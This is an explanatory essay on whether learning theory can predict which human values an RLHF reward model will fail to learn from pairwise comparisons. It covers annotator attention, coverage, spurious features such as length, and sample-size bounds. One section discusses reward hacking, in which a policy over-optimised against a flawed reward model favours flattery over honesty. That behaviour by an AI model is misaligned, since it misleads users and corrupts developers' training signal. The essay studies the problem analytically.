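# Can theory predict which human values a reward model will fail to learn from limited preferences?

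## How a reward model learns from comparisons, and what it means to miss a value

A reward model, usually built from a language model, assigns a single number to a response. Developers train it to give higher numbers to the responses people would prefer. It is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for turning a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Developers use RLHF because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

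*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into two stages. Developers first collect human choices between pairs of responses and fit the reward model to those choices. Then they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the model they started with.

After the first stage, the reward model stands in for the people who made the choices. It often gives high scores to length, tidy formatting or agreement with the user when those people had something else in mind. Learning theory is the mathematics of what an algorithm can learn from a given amount of data. The question is whether this theory can predict which human values the reward model will fail to learn.

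### From a choice to a score

One training item, a comparison, consists of a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a label that records which response an annotator preferred. To get from labels to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry's formal treatment in 1952. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ as

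σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here r is the reward, and the log-odds of the choice equal the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

A reward model uses one shared function r to compute a score from a response's text. It can't store a separate score for each response, as a tennis ranking does for each player, because almost every response is new. Developers usually build r from a fine-tuned language model by replacing its final layer with a linear head, as *ToolRM* (2025) describes. The linear head is a set of weights that turns the network's internal representation of the text into one number. The developers of *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model with 72 billion parameters. They trained the reward model for a single pass over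 the comparisons and found that longer training gave worse results.

Training lowers the loss −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), averaged over the comparisons, where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. The loss on a comparison is 0.69 if the model scores the two responses equally, 0.05 if it scores the preferred one 3 points higher, and 3.05 if it scores the preferred one 3 points lower. The comparisons that the model gets wrong therefore change it most.

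This loss depends only on differences between scores. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt changes nothing, so a high score means only that a response should beat the alternatives to the same prompt, not that it is good. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training recovers the probabilities with which annotators chose, on the pairs they saw. If no set of scores can reproduce those probabilities (for example, because annotators usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A), training recovers the closest fit. Either way, the model is trained to fit the choices, so it learns the values behind them only to the extent that those values shaped the choices.

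### One pair of answers

Theorists simplify the network for most of the mathematics. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) treat the pretrained model without its last layer as a fixed function φ, which turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers, the features. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, r = θ·φ(x,y), and training adjusts only the weights θ. The Bradley–Terry probability then becomes σ(θ·(φ(x,y₁) − φ(x,y₂))), which is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two feature lists. This makes it easier to see what a reward model can and cannot learn from a label, although developers usually train φ as well, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

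Suppose a user asks whether a business plan is ready to show to investors, and the plan counts one large contract twice. A 400-word answer praises the plan and lists its strengths. A 100-word answer points out the double counting. Suppose also that φ has three entries: length in hundreds of words, agreement with the user, and honesty about the plan's faults. Then φ is (4, 1, 0) for the flattering answer and (1, 0, 1) for the honest one.

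If the annotator prefers the honest answer, the feature difference is (−3, −1, +1). Starting from zero weights, the first training step moves θ in proportion to this difference. The weight on honesty rises a little, the weight on agreement falls by the same amount, and the weight on length falls by three times as much. So even a correct label shifts the model more strongly toward shorter answers than toward honest ones, because the two answers differ more in length on the scale that φ happens to use. If the annotator had preferred the flattering answer, every sign would flip. Separating the effects of length and honesty requires other comparisons, in which the more honest answer isn't also the shorter one.

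Length, list formatting and agreement with the user are *surface features*, which anyone can identify from the form of a response. Honesty versus flattery is a *value distinction*, a difference between two responses that matters to people on reflection. A *direction* is a weighted combination of coordinates along which the reward may change. Honesty has its own coordinate in the toy example, but in a real network no coordinate is labeled "honesty", and honesty is at best some combination of thousands of them. *Sample complexity* is the number of comparisons needed to learn something, such as the weight along a direction, to a stated accuracy.

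A *spurious feature* predicts the labels in training but should not decide the reward. Surface features are not automatically spurious. Singhal and colleagues grant that a longer answer may be more informative, in which case length deserves some credit. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) state in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that a feature can influence annotators and still be spurious, because the term refers to what ought to drive behaviour after training. No theorem settles what ought to drive it, so somebody has to decide that before the mathematics can start.

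### Three ways to miss a value

Suppose a trained reward model scores the flattering answer above the honest one. This could have come about in at least three quite different ways.

The labels may contain no information about honesty, perhaps because the annotators had two minutes per comparison and never noticed the double counting. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as a default leaning plus the real difference in value times an attention multiplier, the factor by which an annotator's limited attention reduces the difference's effect on the label. When the multiplier is zero, the label is independent of the difference, however large the difference is. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the two responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Votes split near fifty-fifty in both cases,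 and the Bradley–Terry model treats both as a small gap in reward. Collecting more votes from equally hurried annotators only makes the estimate of that split more precise.

Evidence of a value can also be missing from the comparisons before annotators label them. Zhao points out that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the reward model may learn coarse patterns of refusal or format but nothing about subtle truthfulness.

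In a second kind of case, the labels contain a trace of the value, but training fails to pick it up. Suppose one annotator in fifty checks the figures. The votes then lean very slightly towards honesty, and a few hundred comparisons will not distinguish that lean from chance. More comparisons help here. In Zhu and colleagues' linear setting, the error in θ shrinks roughly as √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes four times the data. But they measure the error only along directions in which the compared responses differ, so if no pair differs in honesty, the bound holds whatever the weight on honesty is. Pukdee and colleagues find that the number of comparisons needed also depends on the margin between the responses and on how well the comparisons connect them. A large dataset may still not be enough, because some directions are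 hard for any efficient algorithm to find even when the examples contain the information.

Finally, the weight may go to a correlated feature and stay there however much data arrives. Moya and colleagues study direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. For the simple policies they analyse, it reduces to the same logistic regression on feature differences. They divide the features into causal ones, which carry the true quality of a response, and spurious ones. As long as the predicted score gaps stay small, the weights that training settles on are, up to a constant,

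θ = Σ⁻¹μ,

where μ is the average feature difference between preferred and rejected responses, and Σ records how strongly those differences vary, separately and together. A spurious feature can gain weight because preferred responses have more of it on average, or because it varies together with a causal feature and takes over part of that feature's weight. Neither effect comes from having too few comparisons. Both are properties of the distribution the comparisons come from, and a larger sample from the same distribution only reproduces them more exactly. Work on remedies accordingly changes which comparisons go into training: *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) adds a chosen set of ties, pairs that are equally good.

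Moya and colleagues say that spurious weight arises "generically", but there is an important exception. It occurs when annotators choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model prescribes, based only on causal features, and φ contains those features. For small gaps, μ is then proportional to Σ times the true weights, so multiplying by Σ⁻¹ recovers the true weights up to scale, with zeros on everything spurious. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues, whose estimate converges on the true weights when the assumptions hold and the comparisons cover every direction. So in this linear setting, correlation between length and quality is not enough by itself to give length a lasting weight. Length can still gain one if annotators respond to it directly. Xing shows that a consistent preference for a familiar format can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, in which case it becomes part of the reward. Length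 may also gain weight if the network represents honesty so poorly that length partly substitutes for it.

These failures look identical from outside but need different theories. Whether a value reaches the labels depends on how people with limited attention choose. Whether training can detect it depends on statistics and computational difficulty. Whether a correlated feature takes its place depends on the joint distribution of features and on what the network can easily represent. Buying more labels of the same kind will fix only a shortage of data.

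### What a missed value costs

An error in a reward model does little harm until developers optimise a policy against the model's scores. In RLHF with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/λ), where r is the response's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits this reward into αq + (1−α)s, where q is true acceptability and s is a spurious feature. If α is 0.4, an honest answer with q = 1 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0.4, while a flattering answer with q = 0 and s = 1 gets 0.6. With the same error in the reward, optimisation multiplies the odds of flattery over honesty by about 1.2 when λ is 1 and by about 55 when λ is 0.05.

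According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), in typical over-optimisation of this kind the reward model's score keeps rising while actual quality levels off and then declines. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a limiting case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In a finite world where people regard no state as perfect, a value function can match theirs on every state but one and still lead to the worst outcome under unlimited optimisation. They illustrate this with a railway junction that has four settings. The system ranks three of them as people do, but scores highest the one that makes the trains collide. The proof shows that such a function can exist, not how likely training is to produce one, and it assumes more optimisation than any real training run reaches.

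Many errors in a reward model are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a reward that is too high by the same constant everywhere and so still ranks all responses correctly. Some errors help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that scoring mediocre responses too low can speed up training, because the policy moves past them sooner. Errors do damage when they favour responses the policy can easily produce, such as flattery.

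### What would count as a prediction

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that reward models favour longer responses, so a 2026 theory that implies this bias explains something already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets out an older usage in which this is an accommodation, because someone had already verified the result when the theory was built. A prediction, in that usage, is a consequence of the theory that nobody had yet verified. Philosophers disagree about why, or whether, predictions should count for more. One worry about accommodation clearly applies here, which is that a theory flexible enough to fit length bias after the fact might have fitted a bias towards brevity just as well.

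To count as a prediction, a claim must rest on a quantity that researchers can measure before training and that ranks features by whether, or how early, the reward model will learn them. The measurement may use the comparisons, the annotators or the pretrained network, but not the finished reward model. For example, "the model learned length because length is easy to learn" is circular if the only evidence that length is easy is that the model learned it. To make this a prediction, researchers would have to measure ease of learning in the pretrained network, then state before training that the model will learn length before honesty from this dataset, a claim that the results could contradict.

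Moya and colleagues' μ and Σ are candidates, since anyone who can score the responses on each feature can compute both from the comparisons alone. Length is easy to count, but someone has to judge honesty, and if the same hurried annotators do it, their scores will have the same blind spots as their comparisons. A ranking also covers only the features that somebody thought to list. The attention multiplier is even harder to obtain. Xing proves that choice probabilities alone cannot separate reward, attention and default leanings, so measuring how much of a value reached the labels requires evidence from outside the labels, such as how long annotators took or where they looked.

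## What annotators' choices reveal about a value

Written as a formula, Xing's model of the choice between two responses, y₁ and y₂, is

log-odds of choosing y₁ = η + βΔ.

β is the attention multiplier, and η is the default pull, such as a liking for bulleted lists or for whichever response comes first. Δ, the difference on reflection, is how much better y₁ is by the standard the developers intend, for someone who has taken in everything relevant.

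If the honest answer about the business plan that counts one contract twice is better by Δ = 4, annotators who check every figure (β = 1, η = 0) choose it 98% of the time. Annotators who skim (β = 0.05, η = 0) choose it 55% of the time. If the skimmers also like long, encouraging answers enough to make η = −0.6, the honest answer loses with 40% of the votes.

The formula draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of learning more. In its standard version, β is one divided by the effort required to get information, so doubling the effort required halves the effect on the log-odds. Xing lets β and η differ freely between comparisons, and says that the theory motivates this looser model but doesn't imply it. Other models assign the multiplier to the person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical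 survey, assigns larger values of β to annotators whose choices track the reward more closely. A multiplier for each comparison is more useful for predicting which values a reward model will fail to learn, because the same careful person may spot rudeness at once and miss the second copy of a contract.

### Hard because close, hard because hidden

Annotators can split the same way on two pairs of answers for different reasons. In the first pair, the answers are nearly equal in value (Δ = 0.2), and annotators see everything there is to see (β = 1). In the second, the business plan example, one answer is much better (Δ = 4), but annotators skim and miss most of the difference (β = 0.05). In both cases βΔ = 0.2, so 55% of annotators choose the better answer.

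When attention is limited, near-even votes can reveal very little about the gap Δ, even though statisticians often regard them as the most informative kind. That view comes from ordinary logistic regression, where a label reveals most about a gap when its outcome is least certain. Xing shows that, for a given vote split, the information one label gives about Δ is proportional to β², so at β = 0.05 a label gives 1/400 of the information it would give with full attention (β = 1).

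The same square determines how many votes are needed to tell which answer is better. Suppose there is no default pull, and Δ is either δ or −δ. When βδ is small, each vote goes to the better answer with probability about 1/2 + βδ/4. Over n votes, chance typically shifts the observed share by about 1/(2√n). The tilt toward the better answer can be distinguished from chance only if βδ/4 is larger than 1/(2√n), so n must exceed 4/(β²δ²).

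Xing proves that no cleverer analysis of the votes escapes this scaling. The proof measures how different a single vote looks under the two hypotheses, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which comes to βδ·tanh(βδ/2) and is never more than (βδ)²/2. Divergences of independent votes add up, so n votes give at most n(βδ)²/2. A test that errs with probability of at most α under either hypothesis requires the two distributions of n votes to be at least 1 − 2α apart in total variation, another measure of distance. Pinsker's inequality says that this distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. Putting these together gives

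n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)²/(β²δ²).

For the business plan and an error rate of 5%, the bound requires at least 81 votes from annotators who skim, and a majority count needs about 270. Both numbers grow a hundredfold if attention falls by another factor of ten. One vote is enough if the annotator checks the figures. Xing extends the bound to learners that choose which pairs to ask about as they go, and finds that they are limited by the total information annotators took in, regardless of the number of labels. Choosing better questions helps only if the answers are easier for annotators to see.

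### Right majorities, wrong ranking

Low attention does less harm when it is equally low everywhere, because all the gaps then shrink by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. Uneven attention can make the ranking wrong even with unlimited data, as Xing shows with three responses to one prompt.

With its rewards rescaled, that example has A worth 4, B worth 2 and C worth 0. Suppose B and C solve a problem by the same method, so C's mistake is obvious next to B. A uses an unfamiliar method, so comparing it with B or C takes work.

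| Comparison | Real gap | β | Log-odds | Votes for the better response | Gap in the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | −0.1 |
| A against C | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 60% | 1.0 |
| B against C | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.1 |

In each pair, most annotators prefer the better response. But if they compare the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are about 1.0 for A, 1.1 for B and 0 for C, which ranks B first even though it is the second-best response.

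The reason is that gaps between scores have to add up. If A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 2.0, then A should lead C by 2.4, but the lead estimated from the votes is only 0.4, so no three scores can fit all the votes. When preferences are weak, the best fit spreads the discrepancy of 2.0 approximately evenly over the three pairs. This takes about 0.67 from A's lead of 0.4 over B, which puts B ahead. A larger network would not help, since the example already lets each response have any score. By the same approximation, A regains first place if annotators compare it with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs. So the ranking a reward model learns can depend on how often developers have each pair compared, as well as on people's values.

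### One number, three unknowns

Developers can't correct for attention by estimating β along with the reward, because choices alone don't separate the two. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer y₁, which is a log-odds of about 0.4. Δ could be 0.4 if annotators saw everything (β = 1), or 8 if β is 0.05. It's also possible that y₂ is the better response, with Δ = −2 and β = 0.1, and that a liking for y₁'s format adds η = 0.6. All three explanations predict the same votes, so collecting more votes can't distinguish them.

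More generally, the model can fit the votes perfectly with any rewards and any multipliers if η for each pair is set to whatever is left over. Ruling out defaults narrows the choice, but any rewards that agree with the majorities will still fit once β is set to the log-odds divided by the reward gap. A Bayesian prior would produce an answer, but on this point the answer would come from the prior, not the votes. Separating the three quantities requires an intervention. For example, showing the same two responses in both orders reveals how much of η comes from position, but not how much comes from a liking for lists.

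### Cycles in Chatbot Arena

Uneven attention does have one visible effect on votes. If a single score per item explains the choices, the log-odds around any loop (A over B, plus B over C, plus C over A) must sum to zero. In the example above, they sum to 2.0. The sum can differ from zero even when the majority preferences don't form a cycle.

Xing looked for this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and pick the better answer. The data cover 57,477 contests between 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which were 31% of the total, and kept pairs in the largest connected group of models with at least 100 decisive votes per pair. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The best set of scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained. Sampling noise alone would produce some misfit, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000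 times from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. The unexplained share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and rarely reached 4.2% (p = 0.008).

The misfit is small: using a single score per model loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after correcting for noise, out of a maximum of one bit for a decisive vote. It is also somewhat fragile, since counting ties as half a win for each side raises the p-value to 0.06. The misfit is largest for coding prompts, smaller for creative ones and absent for mathematical ones. Xing finds this order suggestive because code takes effort to evaluate, but mathematics also takes effort to evaluate.

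Cycles also don't show that attention is the cause. Each item here is a whole model, and the votes come from many voters on many prompts. One model might beat another on code and lose to it on poetry, so cycles could appear even if every voter were fully attentive. Xing acknowledges this. The absence of cycles would prove just as little, since a consistent preference for length or format fits a single score perfectly. Most preference datasets can't be tested for cycles, because annotators compare only two responses to each prompt.

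Some alignment methods learn the probability of each choice directly instead of using a single score. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) shows that two such methods come close to the reward-based result when the cyclic part of the preferences is small. But these methods preserve the pattern of annotators' choices, including the effects of inattention.

### When annotators disagree

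Pooling votes from people with different values loses information even if every annotator pays full attention. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students.

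Suppose that 80 of every 100 users find an answer 1 point worse if it mentions the grant, and the other 20 find it 20 points better. On average, mentioning the grant improves the answer by (20 × 20 − 80 × 1)/100 = 3.2 points. But the answer that mentions it gets only 20% of the votes, so a Bradley–Terry reward model scores it 1.4 points below the answer that leaves it out. Collecting more votes would not change this, because each vote records only which answer a person prefers, not how strongly they prefer it.

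Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. In their three-response example, 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. B is valued at 3 by 90% of people and at 1 by the rest, and everyone values C at 2. A has the highest average value, at 6, compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C. A beats each of the others with 60% of the votes, and B beats C with 90%. The Borda counts, which include a 50% chance for each response against itself, are 0.57 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.33 for C, so training ranks B first.

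These are almost exactly the votes in the table above. Nobody could tell from the votes alone whether annotators had overlooked A's merits or whether 40% of them had good reason to dislike it. More time per comparison might fix the first problem but would not help with the second.

Pooling is often harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the learned ranking matches the average if people's deviations from it are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Problems arise when disagreement is concentrated on particular responses, as with the grant. Whether the average is the right target is also debatable, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But developers who do want the average cannot count on getting it from choices. For example, if B is worth 3 points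 more than A to half the population and 1 point less to the other half, the vote is even, and B is better on average by 1 point. If B is instead worth 1 point more to the first half and 3 points less to the second, the vote is still even, but B is worse on average by 1 point.

Different instructions to annotators can have the same effect as different values. In the dataset HH-RLHF, some annotators picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and another on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, and the one trained on harmlessness did so 4% of the time. The model trained on both parts did so 25% of the time, because its input didn't include which standard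 an annotator had applied.

### Faint traces and reversed ones

At this step, theory predicts that a reward model will tend to miss values that are hard to check and values that few annotators hold. The two kinds of value can be missed in different ways, depending on how the other annotators vote. If 2% of annotators care about a difference and the rest vote at random, enough comparisons will reveal the resulting 51 to 49 split. If the rest lean slightly the other way, because of a default preference or real disagreement, they can outvote the 2%. The reward model then learns the wrong sign, which further comparisons only reinforce.

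Annotators can see length and formatting with almost no effort, so their labels reflect any preference about them at nearly full strength. Labels only weakly reflect a preference against buried arithmetic errors, even if every annotator would care about such an error once they knew of it. Someone who can measure β could therefore rank values before training by how strongly the labels will reflect them.

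### Measuring attention before training

Response times could add information that annotators' choices leave out. Psychologists often describe a choice as a drift-diffusion process, in which evidence builds up as a random walk that drifts towards the better option at speed v until it reaches a threshold b on either side. The probability of choosing the better option is σ(2bv), so choices reveal only the product of b and v. Decision times help distinguish b from v. For example, a hasty person with a quarter of a cautious person's threshold and four times the drift picks the better option equally often, but decides sixteen times as fast on average.

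*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices and response times together recover the average preference that pooled choices alone lose, even if each anonymous annotator makes only one choice. Low-income students would show that they care a lot about the grant by choosing it quickly. The method also did slightly better than choices alone on data from 98 people who chose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later.

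There are two obstacles to using this for β. First, Echenique and colleagues assume that all annotators share one threshold, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), which also adds response times to choices, fixes the threshold in advance. Both assumptions leave out uneven attention. Second, and more basically, the drift reflects the difference an annotator perceives. Someone who reads both answers slowly and never notices the double counting has a drift near zero and takes as long as someone weighing two answers of equal value, so response time can reveal haste but not an error the annotator missed.

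Xing reanalysed 31,854 trials in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the gap in closeness, Δ, was known. The effect of the same gap on choices varied sixfold between people, from 0.45 to 2.70 in log-odds per step. Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap, so response time gave some information about the size of the gap, while a single choice gave very little.

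Response time has done worse with comparisons of text. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested several signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with choices by 227 crowdworkers. Response time didn't help, possibly because the recorded time included filling in ratings and justifications. Agreement among the four annotators of each pair did help, and raised the reward model's score on a standard benchmark by 3 percentage points. But agreement can't replace a measure of attention, because four annotators who all skim will split over a difference that is hard to notice just as they would over a trivial one.

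Gaze is closer to what the theory needs, since an annotator who never looked at the sentence about the contract can't have used it. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, showed that gaze can be measured in a laboratory by recording the eye movements of 24 people as they chose between chatbot responses. Participants' eyes never rested on about half of the words, but this is not strong evidence of inattention, because readers routinely skip short and predictable words. Participants also spent slightly longer per word on the responses that the original dataset marked as rejected, a small effect with no obvious interpretation in terms of β. In the bar task, each extra second spent looking at a bar was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as a full step in quality. That looks more like a default pull than like better attention,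 although people may also look longer at what they are about to choose.

A cheaper check is to ask the same person twice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that one annotator had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two versions of the same request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of this inconsistency, so developers can't use those traits to recruit people with a high β. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention is only part of the explanation, because inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. In their view, some annotators have no settled preference, and if so, Δ is poorly defined for those comparisons. Repetition also can't detect an annotator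 who always picks the longer answer and never checks a figure, because that annotator's choices are perfectly consistent.

The bar task suggests a more direct method, using pairs with a known difference. Developers could plant an arithmetic error in one of two otherwise equal answers, choosing the first answer half the time so that default pulls cancel out. Ordinary annotators would judge the pairs under their usual time limit, and a second group would judge them with a calculator and no time limit. The ratio of the two groups' log-odds would estimate how much attention ordinary annotators give to that kind of error relative to the second group, without requiring a reward model. Xing proposes similar experiments that would vary evaluation time, access to information and help from AI. The method should work for arithmetic, where careful people agree on what counts as an error. It is much less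 clear what to plant for a value like tact, because even careful annotators may disagree about it.

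## How many comparisons it takes to detect a value

A reward model can learn a value that affects the labels only slightly if it is trained on enough comparisons. The number needed is easiest to calculate in the linear setting of Zhu and colleagues, with honesty as one of the fixed features. This is the best case for the reward model, because a real network must also learn the features.

### The error along one direction

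Let z be the difference between the two responses' features in a comparison, and p the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, start from the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much data reveal about unknown quantities. For a linear Bradley–Terry reward, it is the sum of p(1 − p)zzᵀ over all comparisons. If Σ is the average of these terms and n the number of comparisons, the typical error in the fitted reward along a direction v is

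√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v / n).

This Σ is the matrix in Moya and colleagues' formula, apart from the factor p(1 − p). The factor measures how uncertain the label is. It is 1/4 when annotators split evenly and close to zero when they nearly all agree.

The formula is simpler if the features vary independently. If a feature differs by one unit in a share c of the n comparisons and the votes are close to even, the typical error in its weight is 2/√(cn). With 5,000 comparisons, the error is 0.03 for a feature that differs in 90% of pairs and 0.20 for one that differs in 2%. A weight of 0.41 moves choices from 50–50 to 60–40, so an error of 0.03 is small relative to that weight, but an error of 0.20 is about half of it.

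*Coverage* is how often and how strongly the two responses in a comparison differ along a direction. Doubling the size of the difference helps as much as quadrupling how often it occurs, as long as the votes stay close to even. If no pair differs in honesty, Σ has no inverse and the error is unlimited. The error also grows when honesty usually varies with another feature.

A strong preference for something else can make a value harder to detect even when the two are uncorrelated. Suppose one answer is so much longer that length alone shifts the log-odds by 3. About 95% of annotators then choose it, p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.045, and learning the weight on honesty from such pairs takes about five and a half times as many comparisons. Shen and colleagues compare this to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. They recommend pairs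 that differ widely in their features but whose outcome is uncertain, chosen using the model's current estimate of p. The method goes wrong when votes are close because annotators overlooked a difference between the answers.

### Coverage and the trained policy

Zhu and colleagues use coverage to bound a trained policy's shortfall, meaning how much worse it is than the best policy. They set v to the average features of the best policy's responses, relative to a reference response, and compute vᵀΣ⁻¹v without the label weights. If the square root of the result is at most Λ, no method can guarantee a shortfall much below Λ√(d/n), where d is the number of features. Λ is large when the compared responses rarely differ in what makes the best responses good.

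Zhu and colleagues also show that ordinary training can do worse than this. In an example with only four possible responses, a policy that picks whichever response the fitted reward ranks highest falls short by at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons the reward is fitted to. This happens because a poorly covered direction gets a weight that depends heavily on chance, rather than a weight of zero, so the policy picks responses whose scores are too high by chance. To fix this, they subtract an allowance for uncertainty from each score, and the shortfall then shrinks as 1/√n.

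The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy may make that allowance unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves good guarantees for policies that use the fitted reward without adjustment. For rewards between 0 and 1, the proof relies on the penalty to keep any response from becoming more than exp(1/λ) times as likely as it was under the starting policy, where λ is the strength of the penalty. That factor is 2.7 when λ is 1, but nearly 500 million when λ is 0.05. With a weak penalty, the policy can therefore produce mostly responses of a kind that annotators almost never compared.

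### A worked count

The error formula leads to a count of comparisons once one decides what it means to detect a feature. A common standard is a test that wrongly flags an irrelevant feature 5% of the time and catches a real one 80% of the time. For a feature that moves choices from 50–50 to 60–40, the number of comparisons in which it must differ is

[(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 194.

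Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%, and 0.1 is the shift in the vote. Dividing the result by the share of pairs in which the feature differs gives the total number of comparisons.

| Feature | Pairs in which it differs | Votes in those pairs | Differing pairs required | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 90% | 60–40 | 194 | 215 |
| A rare value | 2% | 60–40 | 194 | 9,700 |
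| The same value, with inattention halving its log-odds | 2% | 55–45 | 767 | 38,000 |
| A rare value that only one annotator in fifty acts on | 2% | 51–49 | 19,600 | 980,000 |

Annotators who paid full attention would care equally about length and the value in the third row, but the value takes almost 180 times as many comparisons to detect. Coverage accounts for a factor of 45 and attention for a factor of about 4.

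For weak preferences, the total is roughly 31/(cw²), where c is coverage and w is the shift in log-odds that reaches the labels. The attention multiplier is part of w, so it is squared, as in Xing's bound, while coverage is not. Developers can therefore make a value much easier to detect without buying more labels. If they chose pairs so that 20% of them differed on the value in the third row, about 3,800 comparisons would be enough. If they instead made the difference easy enough to see that annotators gave it full weight, the total would fall to 9,700.

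The fitted weight gets gradually more accurate as comparisons are added, with no sudden change at 38,000, because training a reward model doesn't involve a significance test. The value in the third row has a true weight of 0.20. With 5,000 comparisons, the fitted weight has a typical error of 0.20 and has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. Even with 38,000, the typical error is about a third of the true weight. Reducing it to a tenth takes about 13 times as many comparisons as that.

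### Fitting thousands of weights at once

The count above applies to a single feature chosen in advance. A reward model built on a mid-sized language model may have 4,096 features in its last layer, and we don't know beforehand which ones matter. Testing each feature separately at the 5% level would pass about 200 irrelevant ones by chance. A test strict enough to avoid this requires only about three and a half times as many comparisons. But training fits all the weights together, which raises a different problem.

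With enough features, some set of weights will score every preferred response in the data above the rejected one. Training can then always lower the loss by making those weights larger, so there is no best fit with finite weights. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out when this happens for features that follow a bell curve. If the labels are coin flips, a finite best fit almost certainly exists when there are more than two comparisons per feature and almost certainly doesn't when there are fewer. A model with 4,096 features therefore needs more than 8,192 comparisons. With only 5,000, a linear reward model can reproduce every label even if the annotators chose at random, so a perfect fit to the training data is no evidence that the model has found what annotators cared about.

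When the labels do depend on the features, a perfect fit becomes easier and the limit on d/n falls. If the true log-odds have a standard deviation of about 2.2, Candès and Sur's formula gives a limit of roughly 0.33, which means about 12,500 comparisons for 4,096 features. The limit falls towards zero as preferences become more decisive. In simulations with 4,000 observations, the maximum likelihood estimate went from almost always existing to almost never existing at the limit given by the formula. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to a wider family of features and to other models of two-way choice.

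A reward model can still be useful below the limit because developers often stop training early, which leaves the weights finite. But those weights depend on the training procedure as well as the labels, so the error formula no longer applies.

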